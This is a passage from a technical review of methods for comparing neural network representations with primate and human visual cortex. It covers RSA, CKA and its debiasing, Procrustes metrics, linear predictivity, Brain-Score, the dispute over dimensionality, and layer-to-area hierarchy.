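Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, published one of the first RSA comparisons of a deep network with IT. They tested 37 model representations, which ranged from 99 to 2.9 million units. Fitting a linear map from so many units would have taken far more data than they had, whereas RSA can test a trained model without fitting. The stimuli were 96 pictures of isolated objects, half animate (faces and bodies) and half inanimate. The brain data came from fMRI in four people and IT neurons in two monkeys, though the monkeys saw only 92 of the pictures. The researchers used correlation distance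 and τ_A.

The deep network had eight layers and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its τ_A with human IT rose from 0.03 in layer 1 to 0.24 in layer 7, then fell to 0.13 in the output layer. The best of the 27 older models reached 0.14, and all 27 combined reached 0.17. The deep network's τ_A with monkey IT rose from 0.08 to 0.29.

A noise ceiling puts these low numbers in context. The lower bound is the average correlation between one person's table and the mean table of the others. The upper bound is the highest average correlation any single table could have with every person's table. For human IT the bounds were 0.26 and 0.48, so layer 7 came close to that range but fell short of it.

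To find out what was missing, the researchers then trained three linear classifiers on layer 7's responses to 884 other images, to separate animate from inanimate, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies. They added the three outputs to the network's eight layers and fitted one weight for each of the 11 components. To avoid overfitting, they fitted the weights on 88 images at a time and predicted the distances among the other eight. The score rose to 0.38 for human IT, within the ceiling's range, and to 0.40 for monkey IT.

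So weighted sums of the network's units could supply the missing geometry. The network distinguished animate from inanimate things, but too little of its variance reflected the distinction. A metric invariant to invertible linear maps could not have detected this shortfall in a single layer. Reweighting does not improve the match for every model. The same procedure applied to the 27 older models gave 0.13 for human IT, slightly worse than combining them without fitted weights.

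Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that IT-like features may require training on many labelled images. The experiment gives this only limited support because the deep network differed from the unsupervised models in depth and amount of training data as well as in having labels. Half the pictures were animate and half inanimate, which also made that distinction weigh heavily in the tables.

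### Why a few components can decide a CKA score

Linear CKA compares tables of dot products between stimuli instead of distances. For centred response matrices X and Y, Kornblith and colleagues define it as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the calculation from the four-stimulus example in matrix form. We get the same numerator by multiplying the stimulus tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up the products. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables.

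Principal components make the difference from CCA visible. Let uᵢ be the response profile of X's i-th component across stimuli, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the component's sum of squared responses, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²),

mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / p,

where p is the number of components in the smaller system. Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between components, but CKA first multiplies each overlap by the two components' variances.

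If a component has ten times the variance of another in both systems, its match therefore counts a hundred times as much in CKA. Suppose two systems each have 100 components, and in each system the first component holds half the variance while the other 99 split the rest equally. If the systems share only the first component, CKA is 0.99 and mean squared CCA is 0.01. If they share all the components except the first, CKA is 0.01 and mean squared CCA is 0.99. Two systems can therefore have a CKA score of 0.99 even when half of each system's variance is unrelated to the other system.

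Kornblith and colleagues provide evidence that similarity metrics should give more weight to the large components. In the next-to-last layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 64 units, two networks trained from different starting points shared only about ten directions, mostly those with the most variance. The dataset also has ten classes. CKA also helped diagnose a problem in a network eight times deeper than the standard one, by showing that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last. Classifiers trained on each layer's responses confirmed that accuracy had stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

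This weighting can raise scores in some brain areas and lower them in others. When the scene-perception study replaced RSA with CKA, scores rose in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a higher visual region, and fell in early visual areas, although the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across the cortex. The researchers attributed the shift to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating some of a network layer's units also changes the weights.

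### When RSA and CKA are the same

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that RSA and CKA are identical when RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres its distance tables and compares them by cosine similarity. Centring a table means subtracting the row and column means from each entry and adding back the overall mean.

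The reason is that if Kᵢⱼ is the dot product between the responses to stimuli i and j, the squared distance between them is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both. This leaves −2 times the centred table of dot products, and multiplying both tables by −2 does not change their cosine. In the four-stimulus example, the tenfold stretch gave 0.51 for RSA with Pearson correlation and 0.71 for CKA. If we centre the distance tables and take the cosine, RSA also gives 0.71.

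Skipping the centring can change the answer. Suppose one system's only unit responds to three stimuli with (1, −1, 0) and the other's with (1, 1, −2). The responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between stimuli are (4, 1, 1) and (0, 9, 9). Distances are never negative, so their cosine can't be either, and here it is 18/54, or 1/3. Williams notes that for three stimuli and two units the uncentred cosine can never fall below 1/3. The Pearson correlation between the same distances is −1, since the pair of stimuli furthest apart in one system is closest together in the other. The two systems therefore count as unrelated, slightly similar or opposite depending on the last step of the calculation. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

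The equivalence extends to nonlinear versions of CKA, which replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. A common kernel, the radial basis function, falls towards zero as the distance between two stimuli grows, so differences among large distances hardly matter. Williams showed that CKA with this kernel is closely related to topological RSA, which also flattens large distances. In the layer-identification test by Kornblith and colleagues, a wide radial basis function kernel did as well as linear CKA, but a narrow one identified only 80.6% of layers correctly.

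### Procrustes distance and the triangle inequality

Procrustes distance measures geometry more directly: rotate one cloud of stimuli until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measure what separates them. For centred matrices of equal width,

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where Q ranges over all orthogonal transformations. If one system has fewer units, researchers can add columns of zeros or reduce both systems to the same number of principal components. To ignore overall scale as well, they can use the angle

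θ = arccos( ‖YᵀX‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) ),

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

CKA's numerator sums the squares of the same singular values, so the largest dominate. In the earlier example of two systems with 100 components, the first component holds half the variance and the other 99 together hold the rest. The cosine of the Procrustes angle is therefore 0.5 whether the systems share only the first component or only the other 99. CKA is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Both metrics are invariant to rotation and overall scale and sensitive to stretching, so their invariances do not explain this disagreement.

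Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most metrics into two families. Metrics in the first family, such as regression, CCA and Procrustes distance, fit an explicit map between units. Metrics in the second, such as RSA and CKA, compare tables of pairwise similarities between stimuli. The paper shows that the families overlap, because a simple transformation turns Procrustes distance into normalised Bures similarity, which belongs to the second family.

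Williams and colleagues made Procrustes distance one member of a family of generalised shape metrics. Each member allows its own set of transformations, finds the one that brings the two systems closest together and measures the remaining distance. Allowing only permutations gives a unit-by-unit match, while allowing rotations after whitening gives a version of CCA. For convolutional layers, they proposed rotating only the filters, in the same way at every image position. Most metrics flatten such a layer into one long list of units, so scrambling its positions does not change their scores.

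All of these are true distance metrics, so they satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Many studies instead use 1 minus a similarity score as their distance, which can violate the inequality. Suppose A and B are 45 degrees apart, B and C are 45 degrees apart, and A and C are 90 degrees apart. The angles satisfy the inequality, but 1 minus the cosine gives distances of 0.29, 0.29 and 1, and the third is greater than the sum of the first two. CKA is also a cosine, so taking its arccosine gives an angle that satisfies the inequality.

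The triangle inequality keeps distances consistent across many systems. If a network is close to monkey IT, and monkey IT is close to human IT, the network cannot be far from human IT. Clustering and nearest-neighbour methods rely on such guarantees. Williams and colleagues looked for violations in Allen Institute recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, using responses to 1,600 movie frames. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 violated the inequality under 1 minus the Procrustes cosine, and 14 did under RSA with Spearman correlation. Among 100,000 pairs of artificial networks compared at their first layer, about 10% violated the inequality.

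With a true metric, they could also place the 48 regions in a 20-dimensional space that distorted 95% of the distances between them by at most about 5%. Anatomically related regions were near each other in this space, and a region's coordinates helped predict its rank in the anatomical hierarchy.

The triangle inequality makes no difference, however, for ranking networks against a single brain area. Taking the arccosine of every score converts similarity to distance without changing the networks' ranking.

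### Few stimuli and many units

The theorem that makes CCA useless when units outnumber stimuli does not apply to CKA, but CKA can still give unrelated responses a high score in that case. Suppose we fill two response matrices with independent random numbers, using one row per stimulus and many columns. Within each matrix, the rows for any two stimuli are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is small compared with each row's dot product with itself. Both tables of dot products are therefore large on the diagonal and relatively close to zero elsewhere, which makes the CKA score close to 1, the value for identical geometries.

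Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two random matrices with N stimuli and P₁ and P₂ units, which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) × P₂/(P₂ + N + 1) ).

They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. Its value approaches 1 when both matrices have many more columns than rows.

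They then tested brain data from THINGS, a public collection of responses to photographs of objects. The fMRI data covered three people and 720 images. V1 had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, had 112. The formula predicts that random numbers in place of these voxels would score 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area against a layer of 200,704 units, so a researcher could easily mistake an effect of voxel count for a finding about the brain.

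The remedy is a debiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and adjusts the centring to compensate. If aᵢⱼ is an entry off the diagonal, rᵢ and rⱼ are the sums of rows i and j, and T is the sum of the whole table, the new entry is

aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(N − 2) + T/((N − 1)(N − 2)).

The cosine between the new tables is debiased CKA. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to zero for unrelated data. RSA with Pearson correlation avoids this bias because it leaves out the diagonal. For the tenfold stretch in the four-stimulus example, debiased CKA is 0.51, the same as Pearson RSA. The two measures are equal whenever, within each system, every stimulus has the same average squared distance to the others.

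Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with real fMRI responses, the same responses shuffled across images, and random numbers. Standard CKA was only slightly higher for the real responses than for the shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled and random data, and small but positive for the real responses in several areas. Only the debiased scores reproduced the familiar pattern in which early visual areas match early layers best and later areas match later layers.

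As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the images, debiased scores for V1 gradually fell. Shuffling made no difference for the left parahippocampal place area, a region that responds to scenes, because there was no match to begin with.

They also tested magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, using 1,854 images and 39 sensors at the back. Standard CKA was the same for real and shuffled responses, and debiased CKA showed no match. This is probably because the data are noisy, not because there is no correspondence, and the researchers expect better preprocessing or more data to help.

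Standard CKA scores shuffled data highly for any two systems that spread their variance over many components. Shuffling the images leaves the variance λ of every component unchanged, and the average CKA over all possible shuffles is √(D₁D₂)/(N − 1), where N is the number of stimuli and D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is a system's effective number of dimensions. This explanation is simpler than the one Murphy and colleagues suggest, that CKA is sensitive to a general structure typical of neural responses, because it requires nothing specific to neural data.

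### Few recorded neurons

Debiasing corrects for the limited number of stimuli but not for the limited number of neurons. An electrode study may record a few hundred cells from an area that contains millions, while researchers can read out every unit of the network. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that sampling so few neurons introduces considerable bias under typical experimental conditions, and they proposed an estimator that corrects for the limited sampling of both stimuli and neurons.

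Recording from only a few neurons lowers the CKA score, because each dot product between stimuli is then a noisy estimate of its value in the whole population. Independent errors tend to cancel in CKA's numerator, which multiplies the brain's dot products by the network's, but not in its denominator, which squares the brain's dot products and so comes out too large. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) showed that both CCA and CKA systematically underestimate similarity because sampling spreads each of the population's true components across many of the measured ones. The paper also introduced a denoising method that estimates the score for the full population.

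Both biases favour the area with more recorded units. Standard CKA inflates the scores of wide response matrices, and even the debiased version underestimates the scores of narrow ones. If V1 matches a network better than a higher area does, and the experimenters recorded several times as many neurons in V1, the larger sample alone may explain the better match.

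## Predicting neural responses with fitted linear maps

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance compare the geometry of a network layer without reweighting its units, whereas linear predictivity reweights them first. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the layer's units to each recorded neuron's responses, then test how well these sums predict the neuron's responses to images not used in the fit.

### How the score is computed

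Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, describe a typical procedure, based on the default settings of Brain-Score:

1. Choose a layer and record its responses to the images that the animal saw.
2. Reduce the layer's units, which can number in the hundreds of thousands, to 1,000 principal components. This step only saves computer memory and time.
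3. Divide the images into ten groups and fit the weights for each neuron on nine of them.
4. Predict the responses to the tenth group and correlate the predictions with the recordings. Do this with each group held out in turn, and average the ten correlations.
5. Take the median correlation across neurons, r, and correct it for noise.

The score is

(r / r_ceil)²,

where r_ceil is the neurons' median noise ceiling, from the split-half method described earlier. If r is 0.6 and r_ceil is 0.8, the score is 0.56, so the layer explains 56% of the variance that any model could explain.

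There are two common ways to fit the weights in step 3. Ridge regression chooses the weights β that minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖²,

where X holds the layer's responses to the training images, Y holds the neurons' responses and α sets the penalty on large weights. Partial least squares (PLS), the Brain-Score default, looks for the weighted sum of units that has the greatest covariance with the neurons, then for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and stops at 25. It then predicts the neurons from those 25 sums. If PLS kept every sum, it would be the same as ordinary regression, as Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) note in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*.

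Testing on held-out images guards against overfitting, but these are usually the same kind of images as those used for training. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* points out that we cannot infer from a good score on new photographs of objects how well the same weights would predict responses to, say, striped patterns.

### A one-sided score

Linear predictivity depends on which system is used to predict the other. In the four-stimulus example, suppose the network has both units, x1 and x2, and the brain has a single neuron that responds like x1. The network predicts the neuron perfectly, but the neuron predicts only x1, which is half of the network's variance. With enough data, having features that the brain lacks does not lower the network's score.

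The invariances of linear regression are also one-sided, because the fitted weights can undo a remixing of the network's units but not of the brain's neurons. The two correlated neurons described earlier had responses that formed an ellipse, with 90% of the variance along its long axis. If the network predicts only what they have in common, it explains 90% of each neuron's variance. If we replace the neurons with their two principal components, the network explains 100% of one and 0% of the other, averaging 50%. The network would score 100% on a voxel that summed the two neurons' responses. The same network can therefore score differently against fMRI and electrode recordings even when neither contains any noise.

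### How the penalty brings scale back in

Ridge regression multiplies the contribution of each principal component of the layer by

λ / (λ + α),

the same factor as in regularised CCA, with α in place of κ.

Suppose a neuron's response is x1 + x2 and α is 4. Both network units have a λ of 4, so ridge halves both contributions, and the prediction still correlates perfectly with the neuron's response. After the tenfold stretch, the second unit's λ is 400, so ridge keeps 99% of its contribution but still halves the first unit's. The correlation drops to 0.95, although the network carries the same information as before.

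Canatar and colleagues explain that even with a penalty of 10⁻¹⁴, regressions on layers of up to about a million units behave as if the penalty were substantial. PLS is also sensitive to scale, since scaling up a unit's responses increases their covariance with the neurons' responses. In practice, then, linear predictivity lies between CCA and CKA in how much the size of components matters.

### From Yamins to Brain-Score

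Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, did the most to establish the method for deep networks. They asked whether networks that recognise objects well also predict IT well. They recorded responses at 168 IT sites to 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, shown at varied positions, sizes and angles. They generated thousands of convolutional networks of one to three layers, with random filters and 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of layers and filter size.

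Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, accuracy at recognising objects correlated at 0.55 with how well the networks predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The correlation was 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for higher accuracy, although that search used no neural data. The best of these networks predicted IT responses as well as the best network from another search that optimised IT prediction directly.

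The researchers then built a larger, four-layer network, choosing its design by its accuracy on a separate set of objects. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Because IT neurons partly reflect object categories, Yamins and colleagues also tested whether category information alone could predict their responses as well. A hypothetical model given only the category labels predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did.

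In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned this kind of test into Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how well they predict public datasets. For the ventral stream, its public benchmarks include V1 and V2 responses to 135 textures and V4 and IT responses to 3,200 images of objects. The shared procedure made new networks easy to compare with old ones, but the best networks soon became hard to tell apart by their scores. Among deeper networks, brain predictivity levelled off as accuracy rose, and many different architectures and training methods now earn similar scores.

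Linear mapping has spread well beyond vision. *Contravariance Theory* (August 2026) credits it with many of the field's results, including successful models of hearing, touch, movement, navigation and language.

### Why two networks can earn the same score

Canatar and colleagues offer a theory of what determines the score, using earlier mathematical work on how regression generalises to new data. They work with the prediction error E, which is the squared error as a fraction of the neurons' total squared response. It depends on two properties of a layer's principal components:

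- λᵢ, the variance of the i-th component across the images;
- Wᵢ, the share of the neural signal that lies along that component's response profile.

The Wᵢ add up to 1. With p training images, the expected error is

E = Σᵢ WᵢEᵢ, where Eᵢ = κ² / ((1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²).

The other two quantities are the same for all components:

κ = α + κ Σᵢ λᵢ/(pλᵢ + κ),

γ = Σᵢ pλᵢ²/(pλᵢ + κ)².

κ appears on both sides of its equation, so it usually has to be found numerically. It acts as the effective penalty and can be large even when α is zero. For a given κ, Eᵢ falls faster for components with a larger λᵢ, so regression learns the large components from fewer images. A layer predicts neurons well when its large components carry most of the neural signal.

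The equations are simple to solve when all of a layer's components have the same variance and α is zero. Suppose network A has 200 components that contain the whole neural signal. Its error is then 1 − p/200. Network B has 20 components that contain 60% of the neural signal. With more than 20 training images, its error is 0.4/(1 − 20/p). The 0.4 is the signal that network B lacks, and the division accounts for the extra error from fitting weights to that missing signal as if it were predictable.

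| Training images | Error of network A | Error of network B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 180 | 10% | 45% |

With 100 training images, the two networks predict the neural responses equally well, although network A contains everything the neurons encode and network B is missing two fifths of it. Network B predicts better with fewer images, and network A predicts much better with more. Canatar and colleagues found a similar effect in a real network, the standard ResNet18, where one late layer had the lowest error for IT when they used few training images and the highest when they used many.

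They tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks using the Brain-Score recordings. The predicted errors matched the actual ones closely, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.90 for V1 and V2. Ridge regression also ranked the layers in much the same order as Brain-Score's PLS.

Since λ and W can vary independently, the theory can be used to calculate the score of a hybrid that combines the λ of one layer with the W of another. Canatar and colleagues did this with a trained ResNet50 and a copy with random weights. For IT, hybrids with the trained network's W had a much lower error whichever λ they used. Training had helped mainly by aligning the network's components with the neural signal, not by changing how variance was spread over them.

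For V1, by contrast, hybrids of early and late layers did better with the early layers' λ, and it made little difference which W they had. This difference between V1 and IT may come from the images rather than the brain areas, because the V1 recordings used textures, the IT recordings used objects, and λ depends on the images. Early layers spread their variance more evenly than late ones for the textures, but less evenly for the objects.

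To describe how a layer falls short, the paper splits the error into two factors, E = R√D, where D measures how many components contribute to the error and R measures the overall size of their contributions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, hardly changed the error for V2, V4 and IT but concentrated it in fewer components. The two kinds of network would therefore score about the same on a leaderboard. Still, layers with the same error differed less in R and D than Canatar and colleagues had expected, so existing networks vary less than the theory allows.

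Two networks may make identical predictions even though one has a few units that each resemble a neuron and the other needs a sum over thousands of units. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) therefore limits how many units the regression may use. Trained networks were generally easier to distinguish from networks with random weights when this limit was very tight.

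### The dispute over dimensionality

The theory is relevant to a dispute about whether networks score well simply because their responses vary in many directions. The usual measure of this variation is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which also determines the CKA score of shuffled data. A layer with 100 equal components has 100 effective dimensions, but the earlier 100-component systems have only about 4, because their first component accounts for half the variance.

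Elmoznino and Bonner explain why this number might matter. A layer with one dimension can predict neurons only if the brain uses that dimension, whereas a layer with very many dimensions will probably include some that the brain uses, even if it otherwise resembles the brain only modestly. If this explains the scores, a high score is weaker evidence that a network has come to represent images as the brain does.

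They measured 568 convolutional layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNets, some trained and some untrained. To estimate dimensionality, they showed each network 10,000 photographs and averaged each filter's responses over all image positions. They then used PLS to predict 168 IT sites from responses to 3,200 images. Layers with more effective dimensions predicted IT better, and the correlation was strong. It also held when they controlled for layer depth and number of units, and when they looked separately at untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without labels.

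Overfitting cannot explain the result, because the scores came from held-out images. The flexibility of regression cannot explain it on its own either, because the pattern also appeared with RSA, which involves no fitting. The pattern was also present in human fMRI, but not in monkey V1.

In contrast, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between the effective dimensionality of trained networks and how well they predicted the visual cortex. The study made controlled comparisons among 224 varied models. It also found more effective dimensions in trained networks than in untrained ones. Elmoznino and Bonner discuss an earlier version of this work.

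Elmoznino and Bonner give two reasons for the disagreement. The other study took the best layer from each of a wide range of architectures, including transformers, and some architectures change the spread of variance in ways unrelated to what the network has learned. It also measured dimensionality without first averaging over image positions, so its measure mixed the variety of features with the variety of positions where they occurred.

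Canatar and colleagues tested directly whether averaging matters. When they used the full responses of their 516 layers, dimensionality did not correlate well with prediction error in any visual area. When they averaged the responses over positions, the two correlated relatively strongly in IT. But the averaged responses also predicted the neurons less well, so the correlation was clearest under a procedure that discards information about the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner, however, found a weaker version of their effect without averaging, so the choice of networks probably matters too.

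*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* reports that dimensionality correlates with how well audio networks predict brain responses but does not explain why some networks predict better than others. A network with fewer dimensions than the neural responses must miss some of their variance. Extra dimensions beyond that number help only if they carry some of the neural signal.

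*Contravariance Theory* rejects the dimensionality explanation because different network layers best match different brain areas, in the order of the visual hierarchy. If only dimensionality mattered, the layer with the most dimensions should best match every area. This argument is good when the recordings from all areas used the same images. It is weaker for the Brain-Score recordings, because early layers spread their variance more evenly for the textures used in V1. Results from the hybrid layers suggest that this spread gave early layers their advantage in V1.

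*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) looked for dimensions that recur across networks with different designs and training. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the human brain. This suggests that which dimensions a network has matters more than how many. The result does not outright contradict Bonner's earlier finding, because a score that compares geometries can depend on a few large components, while regression can also draw on small ones.

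The evidence suggests that, among convolutional networks of similar design, those that spread their variance over more feature dimensions tend to predict IT better. It does not show that dimensionality is the main reason for high scores. The spread of variance differed greatly between the trained and untrained ResNet50, yet swapping it between the two networks barely changed the error for IT.

### Fitting a geometry

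RSA and regression differ in several ways, so a gap between their scores does not show how much fitting contributes. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of fitting by comparing RSA scores with and without fitted weights. The study compared nine network architectures, with 8 to 201 layers, against fMRI responses from 24 people to 62 images of faces, objects and places.

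For each layer, they found the 100 largest principal components of its responses to 3,020 other photographs. For each component, they made a table of distances between the 62 images, then looked for the non-negative weighted sum of the 100 tables that best matched human IT. Giving a component's table more weight has the same effect as stretching that component, so the fit could stretch and shrink components but not mix them, which left it far less freedom than linear regression. A second round of fitting combined the layers of each network into one table. The researchers fitted all weights on one set of people and images and tested them on five other people and 12 other images, repeating this many times with different splits.

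Training the networks to recognise objects raised the share of explainable variance they accounted for by 57%, to about 21%. Fitting the trained networks' components then raised it by 124%, to about 48%. After fitting, three of the nine networks predicted a person's distances about as well as other people's brains did. Part of the gain came from reducing the networks to 100 components, which alone improved the trained networks' correlation with IT by about a quarter.

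Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks learn many of the right features but in the wrong proportions. Fitting helped untrained networks much less, which supports this conclusion because reweighting can only amplify features that are already there. Conwell et al. (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, also found that reweighting features substantially improved predictions of human fMRI responses, and that the fitted weights worked equally well on thousands of new images.

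Fitting also made the networks harder to tell apart. Before the components were reweighted, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than the normal variation between people, but afterwards none did. This could be because all nine had learned much the same features, as the researchers suggest, or because 62 images and noisy fMRI data are not enough to reveal the differences that remain. Either way, a study that reweights features may find no difference between two networks that RSA without fitting would distinguish.

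Fitting also changed which layers best matched which brain areas. Without fitting, the best match for V1 was on average 59% of the way through the trained networks, and the best match for IT was at 56%, so there was no sign of a hierarchy. After fitting, the best match was at 48% for V1 and 70% for IT.

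## Matching layers to areas under different metrics

In the comparison by Storrs and colleagues, V1 and IT had nearly the same best-matching layer until they reweighted the networks' components. This bears on one of the field's best-known claims, that early layers of an object-recognition network match early visual areas and late layers match late ones. An area's pseudo-depth is the layer that scores highest against it, so the claim is that pseudo-depth increases along the ventral stream. *STSBench*, a 2026 dataset of recordings from monkeys, still cites this increase as established. According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, the usual interpretation is that recognising an object takes many successive steps, and that visual areas differ because each holds the result of a different number of steps.

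### The founding evidence in humans

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used fMRI responses from one person who viewed 1,870 greyscale photographs. For each of 25,915 voxels, they fitted a ridge regression from each of the eight layers of a convolutional network and assigned the voxel to the layer with the lowest cross-validated error. They kept the 13% of voxels that the network predicted better than chance. The average assigned layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an object-selective region in the rear part of IT.

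Noise could produce some of this order. Random assignment to eight layers gives an average of 4.5. Suppose two areas both match layer 2, but noise makes the assignment random for half the voxels in one of them. That area's average rises to 3.25, so it looks like a later stage. The predictions were in fact less accurate in V4 and LOC (a median correlation of 0.30 in each) than in V1 (0.51). But random assignment cannot raise an average above 4.5, so it does not explain the result for LOC. Most of the voxels assigned to the last three layers lay further forward than LOC, as the claim predicts.

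*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea using RSA without fitting. Fifteen people viewed 118 photographs of objects during both fMRI and MEG. In the fMRI data, the distance tables of early layers correlated only with tables from the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. The tables of late layers also correlated with tables from regions further forward, in both the ventral stream and the dorsal stream, which runs through the parietal lobe.

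For the MEG data, Cichy and colleagues made a distance table for every millisecond and found when each layer's table correlated most strongly with the MEG tables. Later layers tended to peak later, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between layer number and peak time. This trend came entirely from the last four of the eight layers. Among the first four, the correlation was weak and negative.

They also checked whether any layered network would show this order. In an untrained copy of the network, later layers peaked earlier (correlation −0.6). Copies trained on randomly labelled photographs or on images of noise showed no correlation, while a copy trained to recognise scenes showed a correlation of 0.44. So the order in time depended on training with real categories. The order across areas was less clear, since the untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one did.

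Regression and RSA therefore both produced the order, in different people and with different kinds of recordings, but it does not appear in every study. Storrs and colleagues saw it with RSA only after reweighting, and Murphy and colleagues saw it with CKA only after debiasing.

### Accurate networks with less orderly layers

Some of the disagreement may come from the networks. Both founding studies used simple eight-layer designs, and Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, found that many later networks show the order much less clearly. They used fMRI responses from three people to 1,250 photographs and numbered five regions from 1 to 5: V1, V2, V3, V4 and a combined "higher visual cortex". The score has two halves:

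1. Predict each network unit from the voxels of each region, and note which region does best. Across units, compute the rank correlation between the unit's layer number and the number of its best region.
2. Predict each voxel from the units of each layer, and note which layer does best. Across voxels, compute the same correlation between region number and best layer.

The brain hierarchy score is the average of the two. Predicting one person's voxels from another person's brain gave a score of 0.59, which serves as a ceiling. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, scored 0.42, while the much deeper ResNet-152-v2 scored 0.14. Across 29 networks, the score correlated at −0.73 with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

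Yet the more accurate networks predicted individual regions better. Accuracy correlated at 0.76 with how well a network predicted V4 voxels, and at 0.68 for higher visual cortex. A network can therefore improve as a model of each area while its layers match the order of the areas less closely.

Nonaka and colleagues attribute this to architecture. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers, so V1-like responses can appear late in the network. Other designs run filters of several sizes side by side, which mixes units resembling different areas within one layer. AlexNet and similar networks end in fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the entire previous layer.

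To find out why such layers matter, the researchers trained versions of a seven-layer network that differed only in the filter width of the sixth layer. As the filters widened, the brain hierarchy score rose, and units in that layer matched higher areas. The order in which layers match areas therefore reflects, at least in part, how much of the image each unit covers.

They also changed other features one at a time. Adding skip connections or parallel filters to AlexNet lowered the score slightly. Adding depth to another simple network raised its score, although among the 29 ready-made networks the deeper ones had scored lower. Ready-made networks differ in too many ways for a correlation across them to identify the cause.

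The score also depends on where researchers draw the borders between areas. When Nonaka and colleagues divided the visual cortex by resting-state connectivity instead of by the usual areas, the average score fell to 0.04 or below.

### Feeding brain activity into a network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, argue that a layer corresponds to an area only if the area's activity can replace the layer's activity. They fitted a linear map from an area's recorded responses to the responses of one layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. They then put mapped brain activity for new images into that layer, ran the remaining layers and checked the network's classification.

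In two human fMRI datasets, every area, even V1, did best when its activity entered a late layer. In recordings from monkeys, V4 and IT also did best at late layers. Yet when Sexton and Love applied Brain-Score's linear predictivity to the same monkey recordings and network, they got the usual order.

Linear predictivity depends on all of an area's variance across images, whereas the substitution test depends only on what changes the network's decision. Most of the variance in V4 may concern contours and textures. V4 can therefore match a middle layer in most of its variance and still contain category information that a late layer can use.

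Sexton and Love suggest that this information reaches V4 by feedback from IT. They tested this by checking whether one area's recent activity helped predict the other's. V4 led IT at first in raw spike counts, but IT led V4 in a measure of how well each area could drive the network. This timing fits the feedback account, although a statistical lead does not prove that one area caused the other's activity.

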